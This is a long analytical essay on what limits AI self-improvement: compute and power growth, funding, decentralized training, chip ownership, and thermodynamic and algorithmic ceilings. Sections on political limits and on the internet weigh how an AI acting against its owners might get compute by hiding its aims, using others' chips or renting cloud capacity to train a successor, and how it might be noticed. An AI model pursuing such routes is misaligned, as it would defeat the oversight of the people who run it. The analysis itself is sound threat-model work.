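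A grid connection for a site of this size can take years, so some developers do without one. To power Colossus 2 quickly, SpaceXAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 megawatts, and the developers of the largest ones intend to build and run their own off-grid power. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it still depends on the supply of turbines.

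### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A thousandfold increase would take about seven and a half years at 2.5-fold a year (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 7.5), or less than four years at the 2023 rate.

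The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. How many agents a chip can run depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well as on how much arithmetic it can do, and newer chips are better in all three. If 4.6-fold annual growth continued, a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years, but chip designers may not find such large improvements every year.

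Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing power at a single site has also grown quickly, doubling every seven months since August 2024. It estimates that the largest site now, Colossus 2, has 1,246 megawatts of IT power. About one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects the largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. That would be less than double the current record, but growth isn't necessarily slowing, because a builder as fast as SpaceXAI could start a larger site in 2027 and finish it in 2028.

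Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, has 170 megawatts of electricity and about 7 per cent of the computing power that Colossus 2 had at 946 megawatts. Lack of electricity explains only part of the gap, because Colossus 2's Nvidia chips are more efficient and provide about two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt.

Better chips reduce the electricity needed for a given amount of computing, but only gradually. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies that efficiency improved by about a third each year. If efficiency kept improving at that rate for seven and a half years, a thousandfold increase in compute would still need about 115 times as much power. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts,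 including cooling, and data centres like these typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. Scaled up 115-fold, they would use nearly half as much electricity as the whole world now generates. This is physically possible, but the world would have to build power stations much faster than it does now.

### Who pays for it

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. A company can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's compute, but that share can't grow this fast for long. If a company started with a tenth of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would have all of the world's compute in about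 five years.

Money would run short at about the same time. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, in four years it would reach about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of the present output of the United States. Cunningham and colleagues describe this kind of limit as running out of GDP. Spending could keep growing at that pace only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Growth is already slower among the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that their capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which is about 1.6-fold growth a year.

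AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of the money they spend still comes from investors. Investors can speed up the loop by paying for chips before AI has earned the money. They can also stop it early if they lose confidence, even when chips and electricity are available.

### The industrial explosion

These lead times are all based on people doing the building. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI would eventually remove that constraint. Machines have multiplied for two centuries, but growth has been limited by the number of people available to operate them. If AI-controlled robots could do nearly all skilled manual work, mines, factories and power stations could be used to build more of the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. They expect it to accelerate, because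 doubling the factories would also double chip output, and the extra AI would find better ways of making things.

One estimate of how fast industrial capacity could grow starts from construction times. New power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting the time to get permits, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of such factories do so, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

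The other estimate starts from what a robot could earn. A good humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it could replace a worker on $50,000 a year and worked five times as many hours, it would do $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in under six months, and its owner could buy another. Mass production should also make robots cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total ever made. If robot prices fell at the same rate, a 100,000-fold increase in the total made would cut the price by 97.5 per cent, to about $2,500.

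The two and a half years in the factory estimate is more than three times as long as the computing power in chip sales now takes to double, so the estimate is less dramatic than it sounds. The chip industry can grow this fast because it is a small part of the economy and can draw workers, electricity and money from the rest. An industrial explosion would matter most later, once the industry had little left to draw from the rest of the economy and could keep growing fast only if the whole economy grew too.

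The robot estimate suggests much faster growth, but it measures how quickly a robot earns back its price, not how quickly anyone can make another one. It also assumes that work worth $50,000 a year stays worth that much when robots are plentiful. No such robot exists yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the general dexterity of early 2025 robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They accept that people would have to help build the first capable robots, so the explosion would start fairly gradually.

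As evidence that peak growth could be faster still, they cite fruit flies, which have brains, digestive systems and limbs, yet can double their total mass in less than a week in good conditions. But a fly finds most of the complicated molecules it needs ready-made in rotting fruit, whereas a robot factory would have to start from ore.

### Feedback between industries

Several industries could speed each other up even if none could keep accelerating alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as an innovation network, where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. The table below illustrates such a network with two sectors and invented numbers.

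| Change | Effect on the flow of new software | Effect on the flow of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more software | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| 1% more chips | +0.4% | +0.7% |

Software growth would slow down on its own, because 0.8 is less than one, and so would chip growth, because 0.7 is too. But if software grows by 4 per cent and chips by 3 per cent, the flow of new software rises by 0.8 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.4 per cent, and the flow of new chips by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 per cent. Each flow rises by 1.1 times the percentage that its stock grew, so both growth rates go up. This ratio of 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, and growth accelerates whenever it is above one. If slow factories reduced the effect of software on chips from 0.3 to 0.1, the eigenvalue would drop to about 0.96 and growth would slow down.

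World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money: each dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. Many ordinary investments do that at first, but it is hard to keep returns high as spending grows.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI did all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation became infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not change this result if AI took over further tasks fast enough. At present speeds, six years is enough time for two to six rounds of building power stations and factories, so the result depends heavily on how soon AI could shorten those rounds.

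Nobody has measured the links well enough to test this. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Basil Halperin, say that adding the economic loops to their model would require estimates of five more elasticities, and they leave this to future work. Halperin also wrote the forthcoming paper on running out of GDP, so he has developed arguments on both sides.

### Weak links, slow adoption and falling prices

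Economists who doubt that growth would explode often point to the tasks AI can't do. Suppose AI could supply four-fifths of what people buy in unlimited amounts, while the other fifth still depended on human work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output could grow only fivefold, because the goods and services that depend on human work would still be scarce. If the human share fell to 1 per cent, output could grow a hundredfold. The speed of automation matters so much in the simulation because tasks that need people limit growth only until AI can do them.

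Research would also be limited if large numbers of researchers could not usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this objection to models that use historical growth rates to predict whether an explosion will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse work through a version they credit to Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers find less and less to do. Ten million times as much research effort would then raise the annual rate of technological progress from 1.5 per cent to about 20 per cent, even before ideas became harder to find. That would transform the world within a few decades, but it would be far from an explosion.

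Slow adoption would weaken the loop by reducing what AI earns. In the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, executives expected AI to raise output by an average of only 0.8 per cent over the next three years. They may be underestimating AI's effect, but a gain that small would not pay for compute to grow fourfold a year for many years.

Success could also weaken the loop, because things tend to get cheaper as they become abundant. If the price of some kind of AI work falls by 99 per cent and customers buy ten times as much, they spend 90 per cent less on it, and its sellers have less money for chips. Farming, the standard example, employed a large share of American workers in 1900 but became so productive that it now accounts for less than 1 per cent of GDP.

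MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this effect but say they are predicting growth in physical things, such as buildings and machines, which could soar even if GDP did not. This distinction is fair, but someone still has to want the extra machines enough to pay for them. Currently, demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI. Falling prices are therefore a problem for later, when AI can do most of what people will pay for.

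### Political limits

Governments and neighbours can block growth that is technically possible and profitable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over three years totalled $85 billion. By comparison, Colossus 2 had cost about $36 billion when it reached 946 megawatts. Such opposition delays the industry and pushes it towards places with fewer objectors, but has not come close to stopping it.

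A national government can act faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until 1 July, as the legal publication Lawfare recounted in October. The order did not affect the supply of chips or electricity, but it interrupted the loop in which AI earns money to buy more compute. Longer interruptions could do lasting damage, because even small obstacles to releasing models reduce that revenue. But unless an order also forbids internal use, the company can still use its chips for research, where software might keep improving with no new hardware.

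MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that permit requirements would hold back an industrial explosion for long. If one country waived them and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and its rivals would feel strong economic and military pressure to follow. This argument is stronger for factories in general than for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A small country that waived all its planning rules would still need chips, memory and lithography machines from a few foreign companies, whose governments could block the exports.

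These limits would be fairly weak if the AI's owners wanted it to expand. The owners could lobby, go to court, choose another state or buy their own turbines, and their government might want the expansion as much as they did.

An AI acting against its owners' wishes would face much tighter limits. It would have to order billions of dollars' worth of chips, find a gigawatt of power and wait a year or more for construction, without anyone stopping it. Such projects are hard to hide, and Epoch AI finds them using satellite images, permits and news reports. The AI would probably have to use chips that other people had already installed, and reach them over a network. Or it could hide its aims so that its owners kept buying chips for it. The supply chain would then limit it no more than it would limit a trustworthy AI.

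## What the internet offers a growing AI, and where it falls short

Copying a model, running it and training a better one make very different demands on a network. An old story of machine takeover largely leaves out these differences and makes other people's chips look easy to reach. In it, a program gets onto the internet, copies itself from one computer to the next and becomes more intelligent with every machine it gains. In the version Kevin Kelly criticized in 2008, an AI took over the internet's spare computing power in a few hours.

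### Copying a model and running it

A model is easy to copy over the internet. One with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. A line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second can send it in a little over two hours. A typical home connection, which uploads at about 60 megabits a second, would take a day and a half. If every computer that received the file kept sending it to others over a gigabit line, there could be a million copies in under two days.

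Running the copies is harder. To produce a token, a computer has to read the parameters that the token uses, and it can do this quickly only if they are in fast memory next to the processor. A terabyte of parameters would fill 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips or 42 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. A computer with too little memory could read the parameters from its disk, but even a fast disk supplies only about five gigabytes a second. At that speed, a model that used every parameter for every token would take 200 seconds per token. A mixture-of-experts model that used a twentieth of them would take ten seconds, or nearly an hour and a half for a page of 500 tokens.

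Several machines could share the model, with each holding a few layers and passing its results to the next. If the model were split across 42 gaming cards in different places, and each transfer over the internet took 50 milliseconds, a token would take about two seconds even if the arithmetic took no time. That is about 21 words a minute, slower than most people type. Inside a data centre, each transfer takes millionths of a second. The cards could work on many conversations at once, so their total output might be respectable, but each line of thought would be slow, and the AI would lose the speed that was supposed to be one of its main advantages over people.

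### Training over slow connections

Training needs much more communication. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips repeatedly analyse a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model and share it with one another. If the changes take two bytes per parameter, chips training a trillion-parameter model have two terabytes to exchange at every step. The table shows how long this would take over 235,000 steps, roughly the number that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates for DeepSeek's V3.

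| Transfer | Home upload (60 megabits a second) | 1 gigabit a second | One chip's link in a data centre (400 gigabits a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model once (1 terabyte) | 37 hours | 2.2 hours | 20 seconds |
| One training step (2 terabytes) | 3.1 days | 4.4 hours | 40 seconds |
| 235,000 training steps | 2,000 years | 119 years | 109 days |

Real data centres do better than the last column because thousands of chips each exchange part of the update at the same time. But moving data eventually becomes a problem there too. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the technology of the time, a three-month training run could not efficiently use more than 2 × 10²⁸ operations, about 40 times as many as the largest runs of 2025.

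Researchers have found several ways to reduce the traffic between participants. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant has a full copy of the model and trains it alone for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with everyone else's. This cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Participants can also compress their messages by rounding off the changes, sending only the largest ones and adding the remainder to a later message. For the trillion-parameter model, exchanging changes every 500 steps would cut the 119 years to about three months, and compressing the messages a hundredfold would cut that to less than a day.

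Nobody has combined these methods at that scale, and they waste some compute. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight under DiLoCo has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

The largest training run over the internet so far seems to be the one described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, with up to 20 participants at a time. In each round, participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, compressed 146-fold. This kept the chips busy about 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent in an earlier internet run with a model a seventh of the size.

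The paper's figures for connection speed are not quite consistent. Each compressed update was about two gigabytes, so each participant had to download about 37 gigabytes from the other 19. At the paper's assumed speed of 500 megabits a second, the download would take ten minutes, so the real connections were probably much faster. Even with ten-minute exchanges, the chips would have been busy two-thirds of the time. A bigger problem is that each participant downloads everyone else's changes, so its traffic grows with the number of participants. With a thousand participants, each would download about two terabytes a round, so a much larger run would need another way to combine the changes.

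Each participant also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. *Agora* (2026) describes a run closer to the old picture of people contributing home computers. Its 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Each held only one section of the model, so nobody needed enough memory for all of it. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as training on H100 chips in one place. Splitting a model like this works better as the model grows, because doubling the width of a layer quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data each machine has to pass on.

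### How far behind internet training is

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, a leading model of that year. Covenant-72B left that gap about the same, and the gap has probably widened since, as companies have trained larger models. A network like Agora's would need about 2.4 million machines to do, in 100 days, a thousand times the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

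Covenant-72B did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released almost three years earlier. Covenant-72B was trained on only a little over half as much text, so the internet connections themselves do not seem to have hurt its performance much.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, because the networks would have to find enough people willing to contribute chips.

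Two existing networks suggest how many participants internet training networks might find. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, was powerful enough at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin pays its participants, who own about $30 billion of equipment, about the price of a one-gigawatt AI site. Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

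A company with several data centres can avoid most of these difficulties by connecting them with its own optical fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a ten-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of training from training by volunteers over the internet, where nobody is in charge. Long distances don't rule out large-scale training, but an AI would need the company's co-operation to use the private network.

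### Work that splits into independent pieces

Scattered computers are good at jobs like Folding@home, which uses volunteers' machines to simulate how proteins move. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that the network grew from about 30,000 devices to over a million in less than three months during the COVID-19 pandemic. By their cautious estimate, it reached 1.01 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, five times the peak of the fastest traditional supercomputer. Epoch AI uses a figure of 2.43 × 10¹⁸. A leading AI data centre in late 2025 could do over 100 times as much as either.

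The project worked because its founders found a way to divide a long simulation into short ones that could run separately. A volunteer's computer contacted the project's servers when it started a piece of work and again when it finished, tens of minutes to a few days later. The researchers could still learn as they went along, by starting each batch of simulations from the most promising results of the previous one.

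Some AI work has the same structure. In reinforcement learning, many machines can attempt problems separately and send back only their answers and scores. The company Prime Intellect used over 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines attempting problems used four times as much compute as those updating the model, and they could keep working with a slightly old version while they waited for the next. Scattered machines could also produce synthetic data.

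Scattered machines could also run small experiments, which may matter more for self-improvement. If researchers can learn enough from small training runs, as Henry Josephson argues, a scattered network could help an AI find better algorithms even if it could never train a frontier model. Each machine would need enough memory for the model it was testing but would hardly need to communicate with the others.

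### Who owns the chips

In late 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. Their combined memory could hold only a little over a million copies of the trillion-parameter model, although each copy could handle many conversations at once. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of this computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of the total.

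The other 29 per cent, about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, includes chips owned by other big companies, such as SpaceX and Huawei's customers. If a tenth of this capacity were idle at any time, it would still exceed the computing power of the largest single data centre in late 2025. An AI that could use all of that idle capacity could run many copies of itself, but it would have to train over the connections described above. These totals exclude home graphics cards, which would add many machines, each with little memory.

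Although ownership of the chips is concentrated, most of the big owners rent them to anyone who can pay. Two servers with eight H100s each would be enough to run one copy of the model. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, they would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. A copy that earned $64 an hour could pay for itself and a second copy, so an AI with enough customers could multiply without owning any hardware.

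Training costs far more. A run with a thousand times the compute of Covenant-72B would take about 330 million H100-hours if the chips worked at 40 per cent of their top speed, and would cost around $660 million at $2 per H100-hour. If each copy of the AI made a profit of $32 an hour, 2,400 copies could save that much in a year. An AI could therefore pay for a more capable successor with income from the internet, but it would have to become one of a cloud company's largest customers.

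### Being noticed

That would be hard to do secretly. A cloud company checks who its biggest customers are, and a government can ask it to stop serving one. An AI that used computers without permission would avoid the bill, but those computers have owners, and the more computers it used, the more people might notice. DataCentreNews UK describes a small example from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an AI agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

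Official tests suggest that lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on simplified tests of self-replication skills rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, though the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the most difficult simulated company network it had built in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

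Real networks have defenders who also use AI, but British officials think attackers have the advantage for now. In September, Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At that point, nobody had seen attacks increase as fast as software companies were issuing fixes. By late November, the centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, although the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

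The old picture leaves out defenders, who are using the same technology to close some of those weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the British government's work on using leading models to protect its own systems. It is uncertain whether defenders will fix old flaws faster than attackers find new ones. If they do, an AI that arrives later will face a more secure network, even if it is also more skilled, though owners who are slow to install the fixes will remain exposed for longer.

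### If models become smaller

The best argument for the old picture is that capable models may not stay so large. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would take up 15 gigabytes, cross a gigabit line in two minutes and run on one gaming card. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, and that many modern gaming cards could each run a copy. If Steven Byrnes is right that a future kind of AI will need very little compute to reach human level, lack of memory would no longer stop it from spreading. But anyone with a data centre could use the same discovery on far more chips, so a scattered AI might still fall behind.

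At present model sizes, the internet extends an AI's reach much more than its ability. A gigabit line can deliver the text of about 250 books a second, so an AI can look things up faster than it can read them. It can also find customers anywhere and act through any service that accepts its commands. The AI Security Institute studied more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions themselves. Unlike these activities, large-scale training requires fast links between chips, so an AI that wanted to train a much better successor would still need a data centre, and would have to use it either with the owner's consent or without the owner's knowledge.

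## How far away the physical and algorithmic ceilings are

Physics limits how much computing a data centre can do with each unit of energy and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. Mathematics limits how well any program can perform on a given set of chips. These limits hold whoever controls the data centre and whatever strategy they use, so how much they constrain a self-improving AI depends on how far current systems are from reaching them.

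### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, but once a computer has reset it to 0, it has only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings shrink overall, so the surroundings must gain what the cell loses, as heat. The minimum is

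*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Physicists first measured the heat in an experiment that Johnston (2012) describes in *Wiping data will cost you energy*. They used a laser to create two neighbouring traps and tracked a tiny bead as it flipped between them.

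Present chips use far more energy than this. NVIDIA gives figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips, which can do 7 × 10²⁰ eight-bit training operations a second. Each operation therefore takes about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough in principle to erase about 50 million bits. Most of the site's power goes to the chips, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* rates each one at 2.3 kilowatts. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), an eight-bit operation needs to erase only about ten bits, because two eight-bit numbers go in and one comes out. The site thus uses about 5 million times as much energy as Landauer's limit requires.

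CMOS chips, the kind used today, will stop improving long before they close that gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient these chips could become. A transistor that stored a bit with only Landauer's minimum energy would often lose it to random thermal motion, so reliable storage takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy. Even a four-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors, and perhaps 3,000 in a practical chip.

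Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, in proportion to their length and to the square of the voltage. Apart from lowering the voltage, engineers have barely reduced the energy per unit of length in 15 years. Spacing the wires further apart would reduce it, but light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, so the parts of a chip have to stay close together. In theory transistors could switch at 0.036 volts instead of today's 0.7. At that voltage, though, a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings.

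Ho and colleagues' central estimate puts the ceiling at about 200 times the H100's efficiency, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. By the same method, the ceiling is still 170 to 340 times the Rubin site's efficiency, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take 21 years.

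A reversible computer might do better, because Landauer's limit applies only when a computer discards information. Such a machine would keep enough information to run each step backwards, and could recover most of the energy it used. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* credits Charles Bennett with starting work in 1973 on algorithms that discard less. Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratory is one of the few people working in this field, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020* (2020) describes. He wrote in a discussion of *time and energy costs to erase a bit* that it would take a lot more work to show that any of these ideas are practical.

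### How large a single mind can be

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away. Signals between parts of a brain take much less time. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a blog post by the engineer Jacob Cannell, the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at up to 100 metres a second. At that speed, a signal crosses ten centimetres of brain in a thousandth of a second, which is also about the shortest interval between two firings of a neuron.

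A mind connected by optical fibre could be 200 kilometres wide and still keep the rhythm of a human brain. If it thought a thousand times faster than a person, it could be only 200 metres wide, about the size of a large data-centre building. A mind spread over several continents would therefore have to be split into parts that did most of their work alone and sent each other the results. A message would take a fifth of a second to travel to the far side of the world and back, which would be like a wait of over three minutes for a mind a thousand times faster than ours.

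This limits how unified the mind could be much more than it limits what the mind could achieve. Human researchers work together well even when they wait hours for each other's emails, and the parts of an AI could send each other far more information than an email holds.

### Power and heat on Earth

Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. It suggested that this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by about 3,000, which would give AI 300,000 times as much power. The 3,000-fold estimate is too high. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy of all kinds, and 3,000 times that is nearly two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, including the oceans, while ordinary solar panels convert only about a fifth of the light that falls on them.

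Solar panels on 1 per cent of the world's land would supply about 55 terawatts, nearly three times what people now use and almost 4,000 times what the AI sites tracked by Epoch AI use. AI's power use has recently been almost doubling each year. If that could continue, AI would need all 55 terawatts in about 13 years.

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Solar panels on the ground add little to the total, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but nuclear power or power beamed down from space adds new heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Adding 1 per cent to that, or about 60 times present energy use, would warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. The heat the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the direct effect would be about 0.7 degrees, and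 melting ice and extra water vapour would add to it. People would want to stop at around that level, although machines could work on a much hotter planet.

Solar power stations in space could in principle capture a billion times more energy than those on Earth and radiate their heat away from the planet. But a signal would take about 17 minutes to cross a ring of them as wide as the Earth's orbit, so this supply of energy, though the largest, would be the least suited to running a single mind.

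### Human learning as a yardstick for software

A fixed set of chips can hold only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best, but nobody knows how good it would be. Davidson and Houlden made the most detailed guess in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from AI that can do all AI research, meaning it can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ operations. A human brain does about 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning, so the AI would need about 10,000 times as many operations to learn as a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this ratio between 100 and a million.

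They then list ways to improve on human learning.

| Improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for a learner the size of a brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
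| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Faster and richer communication than speech | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains gives a range of about 7,000 to 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning raises the range to 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

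The first row has the widest range. It uses the Chinchilla rule, which calls for about 20 tokens of text for each adjustable number in a model, and applies it to a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses that takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years. By that count, the brain gets far too little data for its size. But Cannell counts a glance as about 100,000 bits instead of one piece of data, and finds that a lifetime's experience roughly matches what the synapses can store. If he is right, the first row drops out and the others multiply to between about 700 and a billion. All of these figures are guesses. The largest gain that Davidson and Houlden could find in the historical record was a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2.

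Their model assumes that the ceiling slows progress long before AI reaches it. The number *r*, which measures the strength of the self-improvement loop, falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, their median value, it drops below one and progress starts to slow after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. If *r* started at 3.6, the top of their range, progress would speed up for almost three-quarters of those doublings.

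Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values. They estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. They assume that software and compute each contributed half of recent progress, so with the stock of chips fixed, three years of progress would take six years' worth of software improvements.

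These odds apply only once AI has taken over all AI research, and only if nobody pauses the process to check that it is safe. The formula also sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute at exactly one, which rules out the ceiling that Epoch AI expects fixed compute to place on research speed. When Davidson and Houlden modelled a gradual approach to full automation, the odds of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, probably because they also assumed a more distant ceiling and better returns to research.

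### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the efficiency limit for its size, so hardware that matched it would have little left to gain. He is responding to Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could keep improving by that factor after matching the brain, and an intelligence explosion might make the improvement happen quickly.

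He reasons that a bit stored with Landauer's minimum energy would be wrong half the time, and that a reliable one needs about 50 times as much energy. A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, and doing this accurately with varying amounts of charge takes around 100,000 charged particles. He treats each nanometre of wire as a tiny device that uses energy for every bit passing through it, and so estimates that wires use at least as much energy again. By this reckoning, the brain needs at least one or two watts to do its work, and it uses about ten.

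The blogger DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that the laws of physics don't require any of these energy uses. A machine can recover most of the energy it used to store a bit reliably. It can also multiply digitally, which in principle needs almost 20,000 times less energy than Cannell's version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell answered that he had meant ordinary computers, which lose this energy, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". Frank, whom both cite, wrote that erasing a bit with less energy is possible in theory, but that it takes longer and the control mechanisms may use a lot of energy themselves.

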